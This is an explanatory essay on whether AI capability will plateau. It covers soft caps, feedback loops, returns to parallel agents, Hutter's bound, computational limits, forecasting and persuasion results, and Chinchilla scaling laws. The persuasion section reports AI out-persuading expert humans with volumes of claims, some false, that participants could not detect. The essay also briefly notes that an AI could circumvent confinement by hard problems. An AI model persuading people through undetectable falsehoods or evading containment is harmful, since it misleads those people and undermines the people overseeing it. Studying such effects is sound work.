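One argument for a plateau is that AI has a soft cap near human ability, a level beyond which progress becomes much harder but not impossible. Plenty of 12-year-olds can learn calculus, but inventing it was far harder. Human writing condenses the results of centuries of observation and error, and a model trained on it can learn those results without repeating most of the work. Once the model has learned what people know, it has to discover new things by trying them, which takes far more work per fact than copying. On this argument, AI should climb quickly to about the level of human experts and then slow down sharply.

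Ilya Sutskever answered a version of this argument in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that to predict the next word well, a model has to understand what produced it, including the thoughts and feelings of the people who wrote it. A model that understood how people's qualities shape their behaviour could then work out what someone with more insight than any real person would do.

This is a good reply to the claim that imitation must stop at the level of the best person in the data. It explains less well where new facts would come from. A model trained on writing from 1850 could not have learned the mass of an electron, however well it understood the writers, because nobody had measured it. But the cap applies to each skill separately, so a model that only copied could still combine expert knowledge of medicine, law and chip design, which no person does, and it might see connections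 that specialists miss.

Reinforcement learning is the more direct reply, because a model that learns by trial and error isn't limited to copying. AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human player without seeing a human game. Mathematics has produced newer examples. OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In late November, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

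If these proofs are correct, AI was not limited to what humans already knew in mathematics, because there was no existing proof to copy. But Go and formal mathematics are the fields where trying things is easiest, since a program can play millions of games or check millions of steps entirely inside a computer. The soft cap is a claim about how much time and effort it takes to learn from the world, and neither example tests that claim in fields where a single attempt takes months in a laboratory.

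### Work that no program can mark

Reinforcement learning depends on checking a model's answers. No program can verify a legal strategy or a research agenda, so developers need a substitute, such as ratings from people or from another model, and these ratings are sometimes wrong.

A judge's mistakes do more damage as the task gets harder, because good attempts become rarer. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts and ten are good. A judge that passes all the good attempts and 5 per cent of the bad ones will pass ten good attempts and about 50 bad ones, so about five-sixths of the work that training then reinforces is bad. If half the attempts had been good, the same judge would have passed 500 good ones and 25 bad ones, and the training would have been mostly sound. A judge accurate enough to train a model on ordinary work may therefore be useless for training it on exceptional work.

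Delay is also a problem, because a research agenda may take years to produce good results, and by then it is hard to tell which of many decisions led to them.

Optimists answer that skills transfer. Breaking a problem into parts, checking one's own work and dropping an approach that has failed are useful habits in any subject, and a model might learn them in mathematics and use them in law. Some transfer is likely, and the whole argument may depend on how much. METR found that none of the evaluations its models designed was useful, which suggests that transfer was still limited in late 2026, though this was only one kind of task. METR's own staff also had to judge the designs, so the experiment was subject to the same problem it was meant to study.

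### Naam on AI that improves AI

AI research is itself partly checkable, since a program can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's prediction error. So even a model good only at checkable work might find the method that replaces the one used to train it. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls this the software feedback loop, in which AI develops better training algorithms and other software, and the more capable AI that results improves the software again.

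Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, accepts that the loop exists but thinks it is too weak. His estimate is that it would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, let alone run away. In a follow-up in October, Naam summarised the steps that led him there:

- Real AI research is harder than benchmarks suggest. OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than the coding benchmarks had led people to expect.
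- Activity grows much faster than useful work. OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per researcher, but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher.
- Training and thinking time both have steep diminishing returns, so even steady progress takes ever more resources.
- Better AI may be necessary just to keep up the pace, because the remaining improvements are harder to find. Anthropic reports that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining its current rate of progress.

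A calculation cruder than Naam's own model gives a rough idea of what a loop of this strength would do. Suppose each improvement in AI causes a further improvement f times its size. If f is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − f) times the original improvement. If f reaches 1, the total grows without limit. A loop 5 to 10 times too weak to reach that point has an f between 0.1 and 0.2, so the feedback adds only 11 to 25 per cent to the progress that people and new chips would have made anyway. Naam can therefore expect incredibly rapid progress by the standards of other technologies without expecting an explosion.

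His evidence comes mainly from figures OpenAI reported about itself. If the number of experiments grew as a fixed power of tokens, a 124-fold rise in tokens and a 1.6-fold rise in experiments would imply a power of about 0.1. Doubling the number of experiments again would then take about a thousand times as many tokens. But experiments also need chips. If OpenAI had no spare chips, the extra tokens could have gone into choosing better experiments or analysing them more carefully, neither of which would raise the number of experiments. The ratio is therefore good evidence that tokens are a poor measure of research, but weaker evidence about how much the research improved.

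The argument from diminishing returns is older than these data. An earlier blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, replied to the mathematician I. J. Good, who had claimed that self-improving machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. If a machine's intelligence grows at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current intelligence, making it ten times as intelligent adds only a fixed amount to its rate of improvement. After time T, its intelligence has grown roughly as T log T, which is only slightly faster than a straight line. Chess programs show this kind of diminishing return to extra computation, and the author found it very plausible that machine design does too. That was an educated guess, and Naam tries to measure the returns.

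Toby Ord's analysis partly supports Naam. Ord shows that growth towards a vertical asymptote, where capability would become infinite on a particular date, is harder to achieve than recent models borrowed from economics imply. He also identifies growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches such a date. If capability doubles in 12 months, then in 6, then in 3, with each interval half the previous one, all the doublings fit within two years, however many there are. If the intervals are instead 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, each being 12 divided by the number of the doubling, their sum has no limit, so progress keeps accelerating but capability never becomes infinite. Even without an asymptote, progress could therefore accelerate enough to feel drastic to people living through it.

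### What the companies report

Amodei's claim in September that AI was drastically speeding up its own development is hard to reconcile with Naam's view. It also seems to conflict with Anthropic's statement that better AI has been key to keeping up the current pace, which may mean that AI is only making up for research that keeps getting harder. Both claims could be true at different times or in different parts of the company, but both come from a company that sells the AI in question.

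METR's review of Anthropic, which assessed how much AI was speeding up AI research, is the closest thing to an outside check. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews' German version of METR's report, explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence was also open to several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

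Even if the software loop is weak, AI could still cause an explosion by helping to produce more chips. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a scenario in which chips cost about $2 an hour to run and do the work of a human knowledge worker. Each could earn $20 or even $200 an hour. The revenue would pay for more chips, which would earn more revenue and train better AI. Naam's estimate covers only software, so it doesn't exclude this. But the argument assumes an AI that can already replace a knowledge worker, and people who expect a plateau doubt that current methods will produce one.

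### Naam on many agents working in parallel

If each AI system is a weak researcher, developers could try to compensate by running enormous numbers of them, in the hope that enough copies could break through a soft cap. Amodei has imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and one paper from Forethought describes the equivalent of millions of top human researchers.

In his October post, Naam argued that extra agents mostly add speed. They can get through many problems faster, but on harder problems their gains often shrink very quickly and may stop. He contrasts this with what the theorists assume. In an illustrative model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. In a 2026 paper, Alan Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, assume that doubling effective research labour makes software improve about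 2.6 times as fast, if the level of software stays fixed.

Small differences in this assumption have huge consequences. The table shows the implications of the two published assumptions and of three of the weaker power laws that Naam discusses. The last column uses 10,000 agents because OpenAI ran about that many at once on Navier–Stokes.

| How research output responds to the number of agents | Increase in agents needed to double output | Output with 100 times as many | Output with 10,000 times as many |
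|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 2.6-fold with each doubling (Chan and colleagues) | 1.7-fold | 570 times | 330,000 times |
| Doubles with each doubling (Eth and Davidson) | 2-fold | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| Rises as the power 0.5 | 4-fold | 10 times | 100 times |
| Rises as the power 0.2 | 32-fold | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |
| Rises as the power 0.1 | 1,024-fold | 1.6 times | 2.5 times |

Naam thinks even the bottom rows may be too generous for hard problems. In his reading, the clearest evidence from larger teams points to logarithmic returns, where each tenfold increase in agents brings the same fixed gain, or to something weaker. Logarithmic returns to the number of researchers could not sustain the software loop if each doubling of software efficiency takes a fixed percentage more research than the one before.

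Simple probability helps explain why returns might be logarithmic. Suppose each agent, working independently, has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem. With 100 agents, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent, and with 1,000, success is almost certain. If each agent's chance is one in a million, 1,000 agents have only about a 0.1 per cent chance. If the solution depends on an idea the model never produces, adding agents won't help. If problems are spread evenly across orders of magnitude of difficulty, each tenfold increase in agents makes roughly the same number of additional problems solvable.

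The calculation also assumes that someone can recognise the one good answer among thousands. This is easy when the answer is a formal proof but hard when it is a research agenda. Large teams of agents should therefore do best in the fields where reinforcement learning does best.

The Navier–Stokes run is the obvious counterexample. Around 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, or about a century of continuous work by one agent. Naam answers that the number of agents measures how much labour OpenAI used, while the important question is what the additional agents contributed. Runs of the same model with 100 and 1,000 agents would help settle that.

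His own evidence is thin too, as he admits. He compares experiments with the theorists' assumptions at a scale of 100 agents, then extrapolates seven orders of magnitude to a billion. The experiments also use today's models and ways of dividing up work. Human organisations took a long time to learn how to coordinate large numbers of people, and there is no reason to think developers have already found the best way to coordinate agents.

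Naam expects that a self-sustaining loop would need conceptual breakthroughs, which large numbers of agents seem bad at making. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a 2024 essay in the series Situational Awareness by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, suggests that simpler ideas could be enough. Aschenbrenner points out that some of the biggest advances in machine learning were simple and rather hacky, such as adding a normalisation step to the network, or changing f(x) to f(x) + x so that each layer adjusts its input instead of replacing it. Large numbers of mediocre researchers might well stumble on changes like these. Still, a useful one-line change can be hard to pick out from thousands of others, and testing them all takes a lot of computation.

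Naam allows that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Noah Smith, the economist who published both posts on his blog, is agnostic about an explosion and isn't sure how much the question matters in practice. He thinks the models are improving so quickly that they will soon be far beyond people in most respects, with or without a runaway loop. Naam's arguments are about acceleration, so someone could accept both of them and still expect no plateau.

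### Predictions for 2027

The plateau view implies that models will still be better at checkable work than at uncheckable work in 2027, by as much as now or more. They would continue to produce remarkable mathematics and software but remain mediocre at choosing research questions or designing useful evaluations. Someone who sees no ceiling would expect the weaker abilities to improve too, after some delay. This is a good test because it compares the same models on both kinds of work, so it would still be informative if governments or developers deliberately slowed the whole field.

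The two views also differ on how much AI will do alone. Aschenbrenner thought that, by simple extrapolation, AI could easily match or surpass the best human researchers by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the well-known scenario *AI 2027*, still projects a singularity fairly soon, and Naam says that influential forecasts imply AI will be able to complete tasks that would take a human years by next year. He disputes the task lengths these forecasts rely on. If he is right, researchers at the leading AI companies will still be stepping in regularly at the end of 2027, on much shorter tasks.

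If LeCun is right, the next large advance in dealing with the physical world will come from a system that learns from something other than text, and bigger language models will contribute little to it. If Naam is right, companies will run many times more agents, but their models will keep improving at about the same rate. It would count strongly against Naam's argument if the number of useful experiments began to rise nearly as fast as the number of tokens, or if a thousand agents regularly solved hard research problems that a hundred could not.

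## The view that intelligence is bounded by mathematics or by the world

LeCun and Naam describe limits of current methods, which a better method could remove. Other limits would apply to any method. No player can improve on perfect play, and a doctor can't work out today how her patients will be doing in five years, however much she thinks about it. People disagree about how far above human ability these limits lie.

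### Hutter's perfect agent

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, asked what it could mean for intelligence to grow without end. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything an agent can act in and get results from, such as a maze, a card game or a stock market. The agent gets a score between 0 and 1 in each one, and its intelligence is the weighted average over all of them:

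Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the expected score of agent π in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates that environment. Simpler environments get more weight. If there were only three environments, with shortest programs of 1, 2 and 3 bits, their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An agent that scored 1, 0.8 and 0.2 in them would have an intelligence of 0.725.

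An agent called AIXI has the highest possible score on the intelligence measure Υ. It considers every program that could have produced its observations so far, gives more weight to shorter ones, and takes the action with the best expected result. Nobody can build AIXI because it would need infinite computation, but its score is an upper bound that real machines can only approach.

Games illustrate this bound. An attentive adult can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and a machine with a billion times more computation would play it no better. Checkers has also been completely solved, and Yampolskiy (2017) cites it in *The Singularity May Be Near* as a problem on which no further improvement is possible. Chess has a perfect strategy too. A computer could in principle find it by labelling every final position as a win, a loss or a draw and working backwards to the opening, but there are far too many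 positions to do this in practice. Hutter thinks there may be enough matter in the universe to build a perfect chess player, though probably not a perfect player of Go.

Chess has a ceiling, but human champions turned out to be well below it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026), when a computer first beat the world champion in 1997, a one-pawn handicap was enough to let the best humans win. Computers can now give up about 2.4 pawns. Perfect play must be at least that far above the best human play, and nobody could have measured the gap before these computers existed.

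Small gains near the top of a bounded scale may still be important. If a program's score Υ rises from 0.9 to 0.99 and then to 0.999, it has barely moved on Hutter's scale, but on the scale 1/(1 − Υ) it has gone from 10 to 100 to 1,000. Hutter finds the original scale more natural, but he allows that among agents close to the maximum, a tiny advantage might decide which of them survived or held power.

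Hutter doubts that humans are already near-optimal at achieving their goals and knows of no good argument that they should be, though he can't rule it out. His argument proves that a maximum exists but gives no way to measure how far anyone is from it, because no program can compute K for every environment and K's value depends on the programming language chosen to write the simulations.

### Four limits on any reasoner

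Some problems are undecidable, which means that no program can answer every case correctly. The standard example is whether a computer program will eventually stop. Suppose someone wrote a program H that always answered this correctly. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then loops forever if H's answer is "stops" and stops if H's answer is "loops". H is wrong about D either way, so H can't exist.

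This rules out a single method that works for every program, but it may still be easy to tell whether a particular program stops. A short program could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it found one. Whether it stops is an open question in mathematics, but someone may yet answer it. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, points out that no increase in performance will make undecidable problems decidable. Yampolskiy agrees, but replies that a machine doesn't have to solve them to be superintelligent, since there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty.

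Other problems have a solution that takes too long to find. Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, a 2025 essay from an investment firm, gives the example of a salesman who wants the shortest round trip through a list of cities. With 10 cities there are 181,440 possible tours, and with 20 there are about 6 × 10¹⁶. Better methods avoid checking every tour, but the best-known exact method with a guaranteed running time takes more than twice as long for each added city. A computer a thousand times faster could handle fewer than ten more cities in the same time. Even the 24 orders of magnitude of extra effective compute that Davidson and colleagues think might be available on Earth would add fewer than 80 cities.

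That ceiling applies to the worst case. In 2006 a team found a tour of 85,900 points and proved it was the shortest. They could do this because the points weren't arranged in the worst possible way and their methods took advantage of that. A delivery company would also be happy with a tour 2 per cent longer than the shortest, though Walsh adds that for some problems even a good approximation is too hard to compute. These results assume that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some problems whose answers are easy to check are hard to solve. Nearly all specialists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

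The Pebblebed essay expresses the hope that engineers could confine a dangerous AI behind hard problems, the way cryptographers protect secrets. But thieves rarely break a good cipher, because stealing the password is easier. A machine that couldn't solve a hard problem could likewise look for a way around it.

Chaotic systems limit prediction in a different way, because small measurement errors grow exponentially. Suppose a weather forecast starts with an error of a quarter of a degree, the error doubles every two days, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches 8 degrees. That takes five doublings, so the forecast lasts ten days. Thermometers ten times as accurate would extend it by just under a week, and thermometers a thousand times as accurate by about 20 days. In the real atmosphere, small disturbances grow faster than large ones, so better instruments help even less. Meteorologists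 usually put the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at about two weeks.

A perfect reasoner with today's instruments would face much the same limit. It could still predict averages, such as how much warmer July will be than January, and give accurate odds for days whose weather it couldn't predict with certainty. It could also recommend a flood wall, which works no matter which week the storm arrives.

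Finally, some knowledge has to come from slow experiments. A ten-year drug project might spend six years on design, analysis and paperwork and four on waiting to see what happens to patients. If AI eliminated those six years, the project would still take four, so it would go only 2.5 times as fast. Hutter similarly argues that an agent that thinks faster in an unchanged world gets more time to reflect on each observation, but that there may be a limit to what it can do with so little information.

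This limit can be loosened more than the others. A better scientist might find a blood marker that, after six months, predicts the five-year result, run a hundred trials at once, or realise that half of them are unnecessary. But if the question is whether a treatment causes harm after 20 years, and nothing measurable earlier predicts that harm, answering it takes 20 years.

### Whether shrinking gains add up

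Walsh also argues that a machine could improve itself for ever without getting very far. He expected AI to surpass humans within 30 or 40 years of 2016, so his target was only the idea that its intelligence would then run away. If each generation's gain is half the previous one, the machine never gets beyond doubling its original intelligence:

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

Yampolskiy replies that shrinking gains can also add up without limit. In his example, the harmonic series, they shrink in the same pattern as Ord's intervals of 12, 6, 4 and 3 months:

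1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … = ∞

The table follows both series from a starting level of 1.

| Rounds of improvement | Total with Walsh's gains | Total with Yampolskiy's gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 1.88 | 2.08 |
| 10 | just under 2 | 3.02 |
| 1,000 | just under 2 | 7.49 |
| 1,000,000 | just under 2 | 14.39 |

Yampolskiy is right about the mathematics, but his series grows so slowly, even though it has no limit, that it gives little support to the idea of an intelligence explosion. It takes more than 12,000 rounds to reach ten times the starting level and about 10⁴³ to reach a hundred times. At one round a second, reaching a hundred times would take vastly longer than the age of the universe.

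After three rounds the two series are still only about 10 per cent apart, so it would be hard to tell from a real machine's early gains which one it was following. It might follow neither, since Yampolskiy suggests that a machine's later discoveries could be more valuable than its earlier ones, in which case the gains wouldn't shrink. Settling this requires evidence about returns to AI research, such as Naam's. Walsh himself sees no reason to think human intelligence is close to a limit, and little reason to think the limit must be far above it.

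### The claim that trained people are already near the limit

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more specific, testable claim. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they argued that there are relatively few real-world mental tasks in which AI can far outperform people, as it has in chess. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They also expected that AI would not far outperform people at persuading others to act "against their own self-interest".

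Narayanan and Kapoor think good human forecasters are already close to the irreducible error, the uncertainty that remains after a forecaster has made the best possible use of the available information. The blogger Scott Alexander objected that there was no reason for evolution to have made people optimal forecasters. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they replied that he had misread them, because they don't regard human ability as fixed by biology. People forecast with polls, statistics and software, all of which get better, and better polling also lowers the irreducible error itself. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that forecasting, unlike chess, gains little from enormous amounts of calculation, so a trained team with simple tools can get close to the best possible accuracy.

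*AI is not normal technology*, a critical 2026 post on LessWrong, objects that if "human ability" includes the use of AI, every improvement in AI counts as an improvement in humans, which would make the claim true by definition. The objection is fair against the broader theory, but the forecasting prediction specifies simple tools, so it could still be proved wrong. The post also says that human accuracy at predicting the shapes of proteins had plateaued at about 40 per cent before an AI system, AlphaFold, reached about 90, which means people had stopped improving well below the limit of the task.

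### The persuasion experiments

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on persuasion, with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. The researchers were mainly from Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

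The human side had several advantages. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had three weeks' notice, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers, from a fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

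| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The lead in the last row comes from the coaching experiment alone, where AI did slightly better than its overall average. In coaching, the debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They used more facts afterwards, but their improvement of about one point could have been due to chance. No individual human's estimated effect was higher than the AI average.

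The AI won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect between the groups, compared with 75 per cent for the number of accurate claims. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

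In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers, whose firm had raised money for that charity for seven years, increased donations by 6.6 pence over the control group, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

These results count against the idea that trained people are near the limit of persuasion, but they don't quite refute the prediction. Changing your mind about a policy isn't acting against your own interest, and for most people neither is giving a few pence to charity. The experimenters also disabled copying and pasting to stop the human persuaders from using AI text, which was sensible but removed the simple tool that would have helped them most. A debater with a file of prepared paragraphs could have sent 300 words in seconds. The tie at human speed suggests that the best people were about as persuasive per word as the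 machines.

The effect also faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising chats, neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The rest of a person's life may therefore limit lasting persuasion more than the persuader's skill does. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would make the effect last. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, and a trusted friend might do better than either the AI or the humans did.

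### The forecasting tournaments

Forecasters often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 on ForecastBench, a test that compares AI with people. Superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of accurate predictions, scored 0.081. The best AI models were already ahead of the general public.

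The gap then closed quickly. In the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a tournament with questions about elections and wars, one bot came 37th out of 551 entrants. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from July 2026, reports that an AI came third in the spring 2026 cup, behind two humans. Alexander, who writes the blog, called this a statistical dead heat. Later in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, having earlier projected parity for mid-2027.

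Parity between AI and trained people is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim. If trained people are near the irreducible error, AI should catch up with them and then stop improving. If they aren't, it should overtake them, so the next year or two of tournaments will be much more informative than the last.

Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, expects AI to stop near the human level. His study found that the markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3 per cent on sport and 6 per cent on box office takings, as if little more could be predicted. Astral Codex Ten replies that sport is a bad guide because leagues use drafts and salary caps to keep matches uncertain. The markets in the sports data beat guessing 50 per cent every time by about 0.04 Brier points, while Metaculus's professional forecasters, who mostly answer geopolitical questions, beat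 it by about 0.13.

Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans at about 70 per cent. He made three estimates of how much room there is for improvement, based on the gains from prediction markets, the best human team and chess computers. Suppose a market gives an event a 50 per cent chance and the event then happens. On his estimates, the best possible AI would on average have given it 54, 56 or 62 per cent. He admits that much of this is napkin maths, some of it done with AI help.

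Those numbers look small, but the averages understate the gain. If they are plain averages, a forecaster who always gave the likelier side 64 per cent, and was right 64 per cent of the time, would have given the actual outcome only 54 per cent on average. An average of 62 would correspond to picking the right side about three times in four on questions where the market favoured neither side, though the forecaster would still be wrong a quarter of the time.

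### How low the ceiling could be

A single task can have a ceiling at the human level. Tic-tac-toe has one, and so does betting on a fair roulette wheel, where nobody can do better than anybody else. Geopolitical forecasting may have a ceiling only slightly above it. These tasks are either very small or full of noise, and programming, mathematics and engineering don't seem much like them.

The general limits can't put a ceiling on AI near human ability, because people work under the same limits. Humans can't solve undecidable problems or forecast the weather a month ahead, but they still invented antibiotics and computers. To show that AI will stop near the human level, someone would have to show that people have already achieved most of what these limits allow. People hadn't done so in chess or protein prediction, where AI later surpassed them.

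Even a low ceiling on each task would let one system have a combination of skills that no person has, as with the soft cap near human ability. Hutter notes that agents that reach the bound can still differ in speed and in how much information they have. In the persuasion experiments, speed was worth about four points even against coached champions.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect capabilities to stop advancing. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that AI's effects will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the machine, where better technical design can't remove them. The lowest ceiling these arguments can support is a limit on how much AI changes in a given number of years. Even the most intelligent machine possible would need four years to finish the imaginary drug project, unless it found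 a way to avoid the wait.

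## Whether more computation keeps producing better models

Amodei's confidence in scaling and the AI100 panel's doubts both concern how much a model improves when developers give it more parameters, text and computation. Researchers can measure this precisely for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The best-known formula for this comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), they trained more than 400 language models and fitted a curve to the models' errors.

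### The scaling law

A language model gives a probability to every token, or fragment of text, that might come next. If it gave probability p to the token that did come next, its loss on that token is −ln p. A model that was certain of the right token has a loss of 0, and one that gave it an even chance has a loss of 0.69. The formula predicts the average loss on text the model has not seen:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

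N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited text. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even if N and D were infinite. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

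Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, so the formula gives:

L = 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 = 1.9367

For a model ten times larger, with ten times as much text, it gives:

L = 1.69 + 0.0382 + 0.0856 = 1.8138

Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so the larger model needs 100 times as much computation. Its loss is only about 6 per cent lower.

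The 2022 constants are now mostly of historical interest. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI recovered the data from a chart in the DeepMind paper and found that the published formula fitted it badly. The DeepMind team then traced the problem to a fitting program that had stopped too early. The corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. The table compares the original and corrected values.

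| Parameters | Training tokens | Computation, relative to Chinchilla | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.937 | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 1.814 | 1.886 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 1.752 | 1.848 |
| 70 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 1,000,000 | 1.722 | 1.831 |
| Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | 1.690 | 1.817 |

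Both versions have a floor, and each step towards it takes far more computation than the one before. With the 2022 constants, every hundredfold increase in computation roughly halves the remaining distance to the floor. If the Chinchilla run cost $10 million, the runs in the next three rows would cost $1 billion, $100 billion and $10 trillion at the same prices.

The correction also raised the floor considerably. The original formula predicted a loss of 1.814 for the 700-billion-parameter model, slightly below the minimum possible loss under the corrected formula. Nobody has observed the floor, which is extrapolated from fairly small models, all of the same general design and trained on the same collection of text.

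### Why a floor on error is not a ceiling on ability

Most of the irreducible loss probably comes from the unpredictability of the text itself. If a sentence begins "My sister's name is", even a perfect reasoner can't be sure of the next word. A model at the floor would have learned everything about the text that can be learned, which might include a great deal of physics and psychology. The estimate of E may also include loss from patterns that this type of model can't learn at any size but a better type could.

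A small fall in loss can make a large difference to what a model can do. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, start from the fact that a model's chance of writing a given answer is e^(−ℓ), where ℓ is its total loss on that answer. If the answer is 100 tokens long and the average loss per token falls from 0.05 to 0.01, the total loss falls from 5 to 1, and the chance of writing that answer rises from 0.7 per cent to 37 per cent.

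A model can also improve greatly on the tokens that matter most while its average loss barely changes. Suppose one token in every thousand requires insight, and a better model raises its probability on those tokens from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. If nothing else changes, the average loss falls by 0.004.

Du and colleagues trained models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters and tested them on 12 tasks. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On some tasks, every model scored no better than chance until its loss fell below a certain level, and then its score began to rise.

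It is hard to predict which abilities will appear at which loss. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* examined five families of models on twelve multiple-choice tests. Part of the difficulty is that a model's score depends on how much probability it gives to the wrong answers offered, as well as to the right one, and the overall loss doesn't determine those probabilities.

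The same gap between loss and ability can also weaken the optimists' case, because a model could lower its loss by memorising more trivia or imitating more writing styles without getting any better at research. The scaling law therefore doesn't imply that AI is close to a ceiling, but it doesn't guarantee that the next fall in loss will be worth paying for.

### OpenAI publishes its losses

Companies usually keep the losses of their frontier models secret. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a series of them in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the newest models below 0.8.

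These values are log-perplexities, which Pachocki equates with cross-entropy loss, the same kind of quantity as L in the scaling law. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. According to ZeroEntropy's *Perplexity*, its minimum is 1, which a model reaches if it always gives the correct token a probability of 1. Some press accounts left out the logarithm. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), for example, gives GPT-4's perplexity as 0.91, which is impossible. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) correctly describes the figures as logarithmic.

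If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 had a perplexity of about 2.7 and GPT-4 about 2.5. A perplexity of 2.5 means that predicting each token is, on average, about as uncertain as a choice among 2.5 equally likely options.

All these losses are well below Hoffmann and colleagues' floor of 1.69, but they don't contradict it, because each body of text has its own floor. OpenAI measured them on code from its internal codebase, and code is much more predictable than ordinary writing. Pachocki doesn't know where the floor is for this code.

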